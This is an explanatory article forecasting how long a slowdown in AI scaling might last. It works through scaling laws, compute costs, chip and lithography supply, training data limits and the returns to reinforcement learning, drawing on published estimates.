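# How Long a Plateau in AI Scaling Might Last: Forecasts and Their Reasoning

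## What a scaling plateau is and what forecasts of its length estimate

A scaling plateau is a period in which extra computing power for training AI systems improves their abilities much less than it used to, or in which that computing power itself grows much more slowly. For about a decade, developers have improved their systems largely by training them with more computing power. Forecasters have therefore asked how much progress would slow if this method stopped producing large gains, and how many years would pass before researchers found something that restored the old pace. The answers affect most predictions about AI. A forecast of when machines will match people at most intellectual work would need little revision for a two-year pause but would no longer hold if the pause lasted fifteen years.

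As of December 2026, a scaling plateau is hypothetical, because AI is improving faster than a year ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the AI company Anthropic and concluded in November that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding and considers it unsurprising in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI).

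### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts as a neural network, which consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. In the first and broadest stage of training, pretraining, developers have the network predict what comes next in a passage of text, compare the prediction with the real continuation, and adjust the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of pieces of data, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a survey by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. Training compute is the number of calculations involved, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

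A model's loss is its average prediction error. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. He notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

A raw pretrained model continues text but does not answer questions well, so developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, people or software score the attempts, and training shifts the parameters towards those that scored well. At first, human raters supplied most of the scores. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and training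 reinforces the chains that end in a correct answer.

Using the finished model also takes compute. A model that has learned to reason can solve harder problems by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. 80,000 Hours estimates that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, could usefully think for the equivalent of an hour, compared with about a minute for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Developers also surround the model with software that gives it a memory and tools, so that it can work through many steps as an agent.

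Pretraining and reasoning training are separate ways of turning compute into capability, and one can stall while the other advances quickly. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports figures from Kaplan's article that show this. GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and their successor o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's in-house version of a composite capability index, the three scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Anyone tracking only pretraining loss from GPT-4o to o3 would have reported a plateau. Reasoning training is the standard example of a new driver, a technique that opens another way of turning compute into capability.

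### The scaling law

Compute and loss are related regularly enough for researchers to write the relation down as a formula, the scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *A* is a constant. The constant *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that the loss cannot fall below, however much compute is used, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss approaches that floor as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion, which is usually small in language models because α is usually small.

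Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows how small the exponent for compute was in the 2020 OpenAI paper that set out scaling laws for language models. It was 0.050, in a version of the formula without a floor on the loss. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute.

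Test scores follow the same pattern more loosely. 80,000 Hours describes a steady gain across many tests from each tenfold increase in compute. Ord points out that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam for strong school students rose smoothly only because OpenAI's chart plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, for both training and thinking time. Each equal step of progress requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so steady progress requires exponential growth in compute. OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4.

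Algorithmic progress means improvements that let a model reach the same performance with less compute, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by those savings. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Together, these multiply to a twelvefold yearly rise in effective compute. In Ord's view, algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach every point on the curve but doesn't change the curve's shape, so the next step still takes the same multiple of the compute used for the last one.

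Raw and effective compute can diverge widely. According to IT之家, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Ord's figure for the 2023 model GPT-4 is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Most of the 2026 models were thus much more capable than GPT-4 but took less than five times as much compute, so the size of training runs is an unreliable sign of a plateau in capabilities.

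### Three meanings of "plateau"

People who argue about whether scaling has stalled often mean different things. Ord separates three: the scaling law itself, the yearly growth of pretraining compute, and the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute.

If the scaling law failed, loss would stop falling along the curve it predicts as compute rose. Theory can't rule this out. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, includes the question of when scaling laws break down, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. Ord is sceptical about the returns to scale but thinks the law may well hold.

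A flattening loss curve would be hard to interpret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, observes that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, and he expects that close to it, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Small differences in loss have accompanied large changes in what OpenAI's models could do. On the company's main test data, the loss (which Pachocki calls log-perplexity) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

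Slower growth in compute can slow progress even if the scaling law holds perfectly. Suppose that a jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 always takes 70 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the jump takes about three years. If it grows by 50 percent a year, the jump takes ten and a half. A slowdown from the first rate to the second would make a graph of ability against time less steep without changing the graph of ability against compute.

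The 50 percent annual growth in compute is 80,000 Hours' figure for what chip production might allow from about 2029. Algorithmic progress would partly offset the slowdown. If it kept tripling the value of compute every year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of the earlier twelvefold, and what had been two years' worth of progress would take about 3.3 years. 80,000 Hours expects it to take three to five. The upper part of that range is plausible if algorithmic progress also slows, which is likely because researchers need compute for their experiments.

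The practical value of scale can plateau even while loss falls on schedule, because loss is an average over a great deal of text and the improvements may be in areas where few users would notice them. Ord suspects that something like this happened to pretraining after GPT-4, perhaps because developers had already used the best text. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord describes the growth of pretraining as having stalled, with reinforcement learning taking over from late 2024.

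In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads a later graph from OpenAI as evidence that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then made a huge leap by GPT-6.2. Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. If the graph is right, OpenAI's pretraining plateaued for a time while capabilities kept rising.

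A forecast of a plateau's length depends most on whether the plateau is in returns, where more compute brings smaller improvements, or in compute, where compute itself grows more slowly. More money, chip factories and power stations could end a plateau in compute without any new discovery, and progress would continue at a lower rate in the meantime. A plateau in returns would last until somebody found a better use for the compute. It could also cause a plateau in compute, since investors who saw poor returns would have less reason to pay for the next tenfold increase.

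### The parts of the interval

A forecast of how long a plateau would last needs four quantities:

1. when the slowdown starts, and how deep it is;
2. how soon it shows in what AI systems can do;
3. how long researchers take to find a new technique;
4. how long that technique takes to pay off.

The depth of a plateau depends on the baseline used to measure it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If the pace fell from 14 points back to 6, a forecaster who regards the 2025 pace as normal would call that a severe slowdown, while one who had never counted on reasoning models would consider it normal.

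The second quantity depends partly on how long developers take to turn compute into released models, and partly on measurement. Many forecasts use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rates each task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs, which puts one-second chores and eight-hour research problems on a single scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 four minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, twelve hours. 80,000 Hours reports that the horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. By September 2026 it had passed 16 hours, but it was only about three hours at an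 80 percent success rate.

The measure is noisy. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. That range spans nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace, so a real slowdown could be well advanced before a single model's score showed it. Changes of pace are hard to date even in hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the last big change, an acceleration, to April 2024 on Epoch's own index, where progress sped up by 90 percent, and to October 2024 on METR's, where it sped up by 40 percent.

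80,000 Hours estimates that new drivers of AI progress have appeared every one or two years, and fundamental advances, on the scale of deep learning or the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), about every ten years. A plateau would therefore last much longer if ending it required a fundamental advance. Researchers can start looking for a replacement before progress slows, because they can tell when a method is running into diminishing returns, and the replacement may already exist in a laboratory. Once it is found, developers still have to make it work at scale and train a model with it before test scores improve.

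The pieces fit together simply. Count in years from the start of the slowdown. Let *l* be the lag before it shows in capabilities and *s* the time until researchers find the new technique, and let *p* be the further time until that technique restores the old pace. The plateau that people would actually observe then lasts

$$D = s + p - l$$

In an invented example, a lag of one year, a search of three and a pay-off time of two give a visible plateau of four years. If *s* + *p* is no larger than *l*, the replacement arrives in time and nobody sees a plateau, which is one reading of what happened in 2024. The formula omits depth because depth determines how much progress is lost, not how long the plateau lasts. Four years at half speed lose two years' worth of progress, and a technique that only restored the old pace would never make up that loss. A forecast of when the pace recovers is therefore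 different from a forecast of how late a milestone will be, although both are called delay.

Most published forecasts supply only one or two of these quantities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the slowdown from OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumes that the time horizon's growth rate will fall in proportion to that of compute. It estimates the delay to particular milestones, assuming no new technique ends the slowdown early. 80,000 Hours supplies more than most. It expects compute growth to start slowing after 2028, estimates the effect on progress, and gives a rate at which new drivers appear. It doesn't estimate how long new drivers take to have an effect, or combine its estimates into an interval. A date alone for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which 80,000 Hours defines as a system that does almost all cognitive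 tasks better than humans, is even less informative. Two forecasters can agree on 2040 even if one expects a long plateau and the other expects slow, unbroken progress.

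## Why the returns to training scale might fall

The timing and severity of a plateau would depend on what runs short first. A shortage of money, construction time, chips or electricity would slow the growth of compute. A shortage of text, or a limit to what reinforcement learning can teach, would reduce what developers get from the compute they have. Forecasters calculated most of these limits in 2025. Figures from late 2026 support some of their calculations and cast doubt on others.

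### Money

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, calculates what happens to compute once companies can't raise their spending any further. The calculation starts from the training system, the collection of chips on which a developer trains one model, and compares three of them:

| Year | Chips | Calculations per second | Cost | FLOP in one training run |
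|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 | 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | – | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 | 10<sup>20</sup> | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The speed of a system rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from spending, since the cost of a system grows 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. The rest comes from rising price-performance, the amount of computation one dollar buys. Including buildings and networking, 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second cost about $45,000 in 2024 and $22,000 in 2026, an improvement of about 1.4-fold a year.

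On that trend a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first figure borderline plausible and the second out of reach, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, only cheaper computation is left, and growth falls from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold. The six years from 2022 to 2028 multiply compute by about 2,000. At the lower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase takes *t* years:

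$$3.55^{6} \approx 2{,}000, \qquad 1.4^{\,t} = 2{,}000 \;\Rightarrow\; t = \frac{\ln 2{,}000}{\ln 1.4} \approx 22.6$$

It would therefore be complete in about 2050.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that spending stays flat for two decades. One reader who replied to Nesov guessed that chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, or about 1.55-fold together. Nesov reached the same rate by assuming that spending would grow 10 percent a year on top of the 1.4-fold gain in price-performance. The precedent for rising spending was the dot-com boom, whose largest projects cost $19–26 billion in today's money. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford three or four times as much per year. At 1.55-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years and ends around 2045. Nesov still predicted "wailing and gnashing of teeth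 in the early 2030s" before investment recovered from a lower level.

Other readers gave reasons to shorten or lengthen the estimate. Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, but Nesov calculated that removing every avoidable margin would save at most 2.8 years, and only once. If margins fell before 2029, the saving would mostly enlarge the boom and make the later slowdown look sharper. Another reader doubted that chips would keep improving at the usual rate if chipmakers' revenue, and with it their research budgets, stopped growing. If chips improved more slowly, even 22 years would be too short. Nesov described the 1.4-fold trend as a starting point to adjust from and did not claim to know how the industry would sustain it.

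The 17- and 22-year figures are estimates of how long compute would take to repeat its recent growth, not forecasts of how long a plateau would last. A new technique could restore progress much sooner. Nesov did not particularly expect this scenario, which assumes that reasoning training fails to scale and that no other transformative advance arrives before 2045.

Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent on a year earlier, with $720–740 billion planned for the full year. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be a rise of roughly 60 percent if the bank is counting the same four companies. Both growth rates are well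 below Nesov's trend, in which the cost of a single training system rises 135 percent a year. A $770 billion system would cost slightly more than the four companies' entire planned capital spending for 2026, which covers all their products and customers. To stay on the trend to 2030, developers would have to put a fast-growing share of the money into one system.

The companies are also running out of their own cash. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026. They are borrowing to cover the shortfall, and the four big spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. The cloud company Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in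 its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). That is about when Nesov expected the money to stop growing, although one company's plan is weak evidence about an industry.

Revenue is the main reason to think spending can continue. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at around $100 billion a year and finds that its growth has accelerated, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Growth of a little over threefold a year would take it to $10 trillion around 2030. Nesov had reasoned that AI not much better than 2025's would earn a successful company about $100 billion a year, roughly what a technology giant earns from something mildly useful to everyone. AI that could do a good part of people's jobs, he reasoned, would draw on a market worth tens of trillions.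 The industry as a whole now earns about $100 billion a year, and its growth has not slowed. If similar growth continues for two more years, money will no longer be the limit for 2029. If growth stopped now, companies that already spend more than they take in would struggle to keep their current budgets, let alone double them.

### Construction time

Even willing investors have to wait for buildings and factories. Epoch AI models this with lead times, meaning the time between planning a project and deploying the AI model that comes out of it. Its argument assumes that nobody will pay for a thousandfold expansion in one go, because a mistake would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors expand in steps, look at how much the resulting product earns, and then decide on the next step. The larger the step, the longer they wait for that information:

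| What limits the developer | Developer's compute investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

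Epoch AI concludes from these estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When Epoch made the calculation, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the added lead times accumulate over successive expansions and delay the cluster to about 2035.

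This slowdown is much gentler than Nesov's because investors in Epoch's forecast keep raising their spending after each success, while Nesov's reach a ceiling. Reaching a trillion dollars in 2035 still requires spending to grow an average of about 50 percent a year. If price-performance also kept improving 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year over the decade, and a 2,000-fold increase would take ten years.

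Epoch AI lists several weaknesses in its own model. The model describes a developer's whole stock of compute, so training runs could grow faster than the stock for a year or two if the developer gave them a larger share. Investors might not need to wait for sales if benchmarks became good enough to predict them. Companies can seek permits before they have the funding, and a government could pay to speed everything up. The model also leaves out some possible delays, such as the time needed to train enough construction workers. The essay is also inconsistent about its central number. Most of it adds a year for each tenfold increase, but a passage on uncertainty treats eight months as the standard figure and four as plausible.

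In the best-known example of faster construction, Elon Musk's company xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the year or two that Epoch AI considers typical. Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor research firm, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that data centres now take less than a year to build, and that Amazon has built some in eight months. A chip factory still takes two or three years. On these figures, the construction times in Epoch's table are too long for data centres but look about right for factories, which matter most for the later steps.

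Investors have also been less cautious than the model assumes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has committed to more than $1 trillion of future purchases and leases, 聯合新聞網 reports. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on the Colossus data centres in 2027, about three times its total investment budget for 2026, according to Finance.ua. Neither company is waiting to see how the last expansion pays off. Microsoft, however, spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

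### Chips and electricity

Production of AI chips has grown much faster than chip production as a whole because manufacturers moved capacity over from phones and computers, but that can't go on much longer. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all of the leading ones. After one more doubling, output could grow only as fast as TSMC built factories. Those factories depend on machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at maximum output, ASML might allow chip production to grow by only 20 percent a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30 percent a year, compute would grow by 56 percent a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), which 80,000 Hours rounds to 50 percent.

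Nesov and his critic arrived at almost the same rate in 2025, and the agreement is reassuring, but later forecasts add less than they seem to. 80,000 Hours cites Patel's interview for its figure, and other forecasters have built on it as well, so the calculation behind it deserves a closer look. A gigawatt is the usual unit for the size of AI data centres. To fill one gigawatt with Nvidia's Rubin chips, Patel explains, manufacturers need about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced kind, each of which passes through an EUV machine 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so the number of machines needed to produce a gigawatt of chips in a year is

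$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760} \approx 3.4$$

Patel assumes that producing a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes 3.5 lithography machines. The industry had 250 to 300 of these machines at the start of 2026. ASML was making about 70 a year and, in Patel's estimate, would make slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 machines, which in theory could produce at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of wanting one gigawatt a week, or 52 a year, which is about a quarter of that maximum.

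The machines allow for much more compute, but they limit how fast it can grow. Adding 100 machines a year to a stock of 600 increases it by about 17 percent, close to the 20 percent that 80,000 Hours uses.

ASML has since announced faster expansion than Patel expected. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports plans for 30 percent more capacity in 2027 and possibly another 30 percent in 2028. Starting from Patel's 70 machines a year, that would mean about 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028. If output then stayed at 118, the industry would have around 790 machines by the end of the decade instead of 700, or 13 percent more. *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive still expects demand to exceed supply in both years and is looking for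 ways to add more capacity in 2028. ASML also sells upgrades that make existing machines faster, which Patel left out for simplicity, so 20 percent a year may be too low.

TSMC is expanding too. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), compared with the $150 billion that 80,000 Hours counts for the last five years combined. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, describes nearly 25 construction projects, including an additional factory in Tainan that should start production in early 2028. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual yearly expansion, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. By Patel's conversion, the wafers added in 2028 could supply about 38 gigawatts of AI chips a year if all of them were used for AI.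 These plans make a chip shortage before 2029 less severe, but neither company has published firm numbers for the years after that.

Forecasts for 2030 still vary widely. The energy news site EnergyNow (2026) reports an analytics firm's estimate that manufacturers will produce 25 gigawatts of AI chips that year, within a range of 18 to 35. That is an eighth of Patel's maximum of 200 gigawatts. The gap is partly because the firm expects AI to use only about 30 percent of EUV capacity, but that share would still allow 60 gigawatts, so the firm must also expect other parts of the supply chain to limit production. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Patel's estimate, projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031. Annual growth falls from a historical 3.4-fold to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold in 2031. These figures exclude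 improvements in the chips themselves. If those add 30 percent a year, growth in 2031 would be about 1.6-fold, again close to the other estimates.

Skilled labour could set another limit. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that a shortage of qualified people will probably prevent manufacturers from supplying more than 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. That would be enough for about 20 million training runs of the size Nesov projected for 2028, so the limit rules out some extreme scenarios but would not constrain any ordinary training run.

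Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, finds no compelling obstacle to continued scaling this decade in money, chips, power or data. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, partly because a frontier training run used only about 2.5 percent of the world's leading AI chips, so training runs could grow faster than the chip supply. The report expects that supply to grow 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold in five years. A 1,000-fold increase in training compute would then raise a single run's share of the chips from 2.5 percent to about 39 percent, unless runs also became longer. Developers could keep up the old trend until 2030 this way, but they would then have little room to raise that share further. Growth in training compute could therefore slow sharply after 2030 even if Epoch's forecast for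 this decade is right.

Electricity looks like a softer limit than chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that if sales of AI chips stay at their current level, the chips will use at least 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, and that a further tenfold increase would take that to 40 percent or more. Supplying that much would require a huge number of new power plants, which need skilled workers and could be blocked by regulators. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price for it. Patel also thinks power plants and data centres are far simpler to build than advanced chips.

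### Text

More compute helps pretraining only if there is enough text to train on. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a fixed amount of compute, they can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more, and one ratio of tokens to parameters gives the lowest loss. Nesov cites a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments and about 40 from Meta's later work on Llama 3.

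Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, need much more text per active parameter than ordinary models do. A sparse model contains many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters it passes through are called active, and they account for almost all the compute the token uses. The other parameters must also be trained, and each sub-network learns only from the tokens that reach it, so the most compute-efficient training uses more text per active parameter. In the experiments that Nesov cites, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters was about three times that of an ordinary model when one parameter in eight was active, and six times when one in 32 was. If an ordinary model needs 40 tokens per parameter, the sparser of these models needs 240 per active parameter. Counted over all its parameters, that is only 7.5 tokens each, far fewer than in an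 ordinary model.

Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. With 240 tokens per active parameter, the number of tokens *D* that a training run of *C* calculations requires is therefore

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{240\,C}{6}}$$

This gives 400 trillion tokens for the 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that Nesov expected a 2026 training system to deliver, and 1,400 trillion for the 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP of a 2028 system. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of it of poor quality. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

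Developers can train a model on the same text several times. In a 2023 experiment that Nesov describes, text repeated up to about five times was nearly as good as fresh text, and repetition remained somewhat useful up to about 15 times. Forty trillion tokens repeated five times make 200 trillion, half of what the 2026 system would need. By 2028 a developer would have to collect 100 trillion good tokens and repeat them 14 times, which Nesov thought would probably not work well. One reader objected that the experiment used less than a trillion tokens, and that much larger collections already contain many explanations of the same ideas, so repeating them might help less. Nesov pointed out that in the same experiment, training twice on the better half of a collection produced a better model than training once on all of it. Choosing what to repeat may therefore matter more than the number of repetitions.

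Pretraining has not reached this limit so far. 80,000 Hours reports that larger pretraining runs were still producing gains in 2026. It cites Anthropic's Mythos, which scored well above the trend on a set of benchmarks, most likely because its pretraining run was much larger. This fits Nesov's estimate that the serious shortage would come in 2028 or later. The shortage may come later still for a developer that trains with less compute than Nesov assumed. According to figures Kaplan disclosed, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which by the same formula requires at most 63 trillion tokens.

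Developers can also have models write new training data. For example, a model attempts 100,000 mathematics problems, software checks the answers, and the correct solutions are used to train the next model, which can then solve harder problems. 80,000 Hours considers such material better than most of the internet, because it contains the full reasoning and is known to be right. Epoch AI expects generated data, together with images and video, to make up for the shortage of text until 2030. The method works best where a computer can check the answer. Without some check of this kind, training models on their own output can make them worse. Generated data and reinforcement learning both rely on a model producing something better than what it learned from, so how much generated data can replace human text depends on what reinforcement learning can teach.

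### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might create new abilities, or it might only make a model use reliably what it had already learned in pretraining. In the second case a shortage of text would eventually hold back reasoning too. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

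$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A hypothetical example shows why the measure is informative. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second never. On a single attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 percent and the original 1 percent. But the original model overtakes it at 69 attempts per problem, and at 400 it solves 98 percent on average while the trained model stays at 50 percent. Training has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

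Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found this pattern in real models in 2025, as Nesov recounts. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Changing the training method hardly affected the crossing point, while further training moved it to fewer attempts. Another team brought a model close to the level of reasoning models by showing it only 1,000 worked examples, which is easier to explain if the model already had the ability.

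Nesov took this as a warning but left the question open, since nobody outside the companies had tested reinforcement learning at large scale. The Tsinghua experiment covered at most 450 training steps. One reader pointed to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes computer-checked proofs, whose score was still rising between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts. Nesov answered that a fair test would need the same figures for the model before training. Another reader argued that training could lead to lasting progress even if it only draws out abilities a model already has. If training makes a model's first attempt as good as the best of its previous hundred, developers can pretrain a new model on its answers, and the new model's best of a hundred should be better still. Nobody in the discussion could say how soon the gains from each round would shrink.

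In October 2025, Ord objected that reinforcement learning takes too much compute for the improvement it brings. On OpenAI's charts for o1, giving the model 100 times as much thinking time raised its score on a mathematics exam from about 20 to 80 percent, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through training alone would take 10,000 times as much training compute. A later chart that included o3 showed a similar rise, from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord estimated that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. One reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction for every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to find out whether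 one answer was right.

Companies could afford to scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first because they started from almost nothing. When reinforcement learning grows from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 10 percent, the total cost of training rises by only 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord believed that companies were close to that point and that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over.

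By October 2026 the companies had passed that point. According to the 80,000 Hours survey, reinforcement learning now accounts for most training compute and can grow only as fast as the total. Yet progress in the meantime was faster than expected. In August 2025 the survey's author had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Models had effectively solved it by September 2026, and AI has since solved many mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The pretrained models of 2025 seem very unlikely to have found those solutions with a few hundred more attempts, so the low ceiling suggested by the Tsinghua results didn't hold for frontier systems.

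The results give more support to Ord's account of where the gains come from. He thought reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models think for longer, and the mathematical successes took very large amounts of thinking. On one Millennium Prize problem, OpenAI's models wrote over 100 billion tokens, which 80,000 Hours equates to more than a thousand years of human thought. But larger pretraining runs and better practice tasks also contributed, and no published experiment separates their effects from those of reinforcement learning.

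If Ord's rate still holds, the pace of progress from reinforcement learning depends heavily on how fast compute grows. A 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute takes less than seven years if compute grows fourfold a year, and about 23 years if it grows by 50 percent a year. A slowdown in compute growth would then hold back reasoning training as much as pretraining, unless researchers found more efficient ways to do it. Progress would probably slow most on work that a computer can't easily check. 80,000 Hours sees some spillover from mathematics and programming into fields such as legal reasoning, and developers can have AI models grade answers on business strategy or writing. But grading those answers takes more time and compute than checking a proof, so progress there depends even more on continued growth in compute.

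## How slower compute growth would slow AI progress

If compute growth falls from about fourfold a year to 1.5-fold, the effect on AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from compute. Developers need compute to train models and researchers need it to test new methods, so a slowdown could also hold back the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make up for smaller training runs. Parker Whitfill of MIT, the independent researcher Ben Snodin and Joel Becker of METR modeled both effects in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). They conclude that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute's exponential growth rate halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

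### From compute to time horizon

Let *Y* be the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, *C* the training compute, and *A* a multiplier that measures how far current algorithms stretch each calculation. The model begins with

$$Y = F(AC)$$

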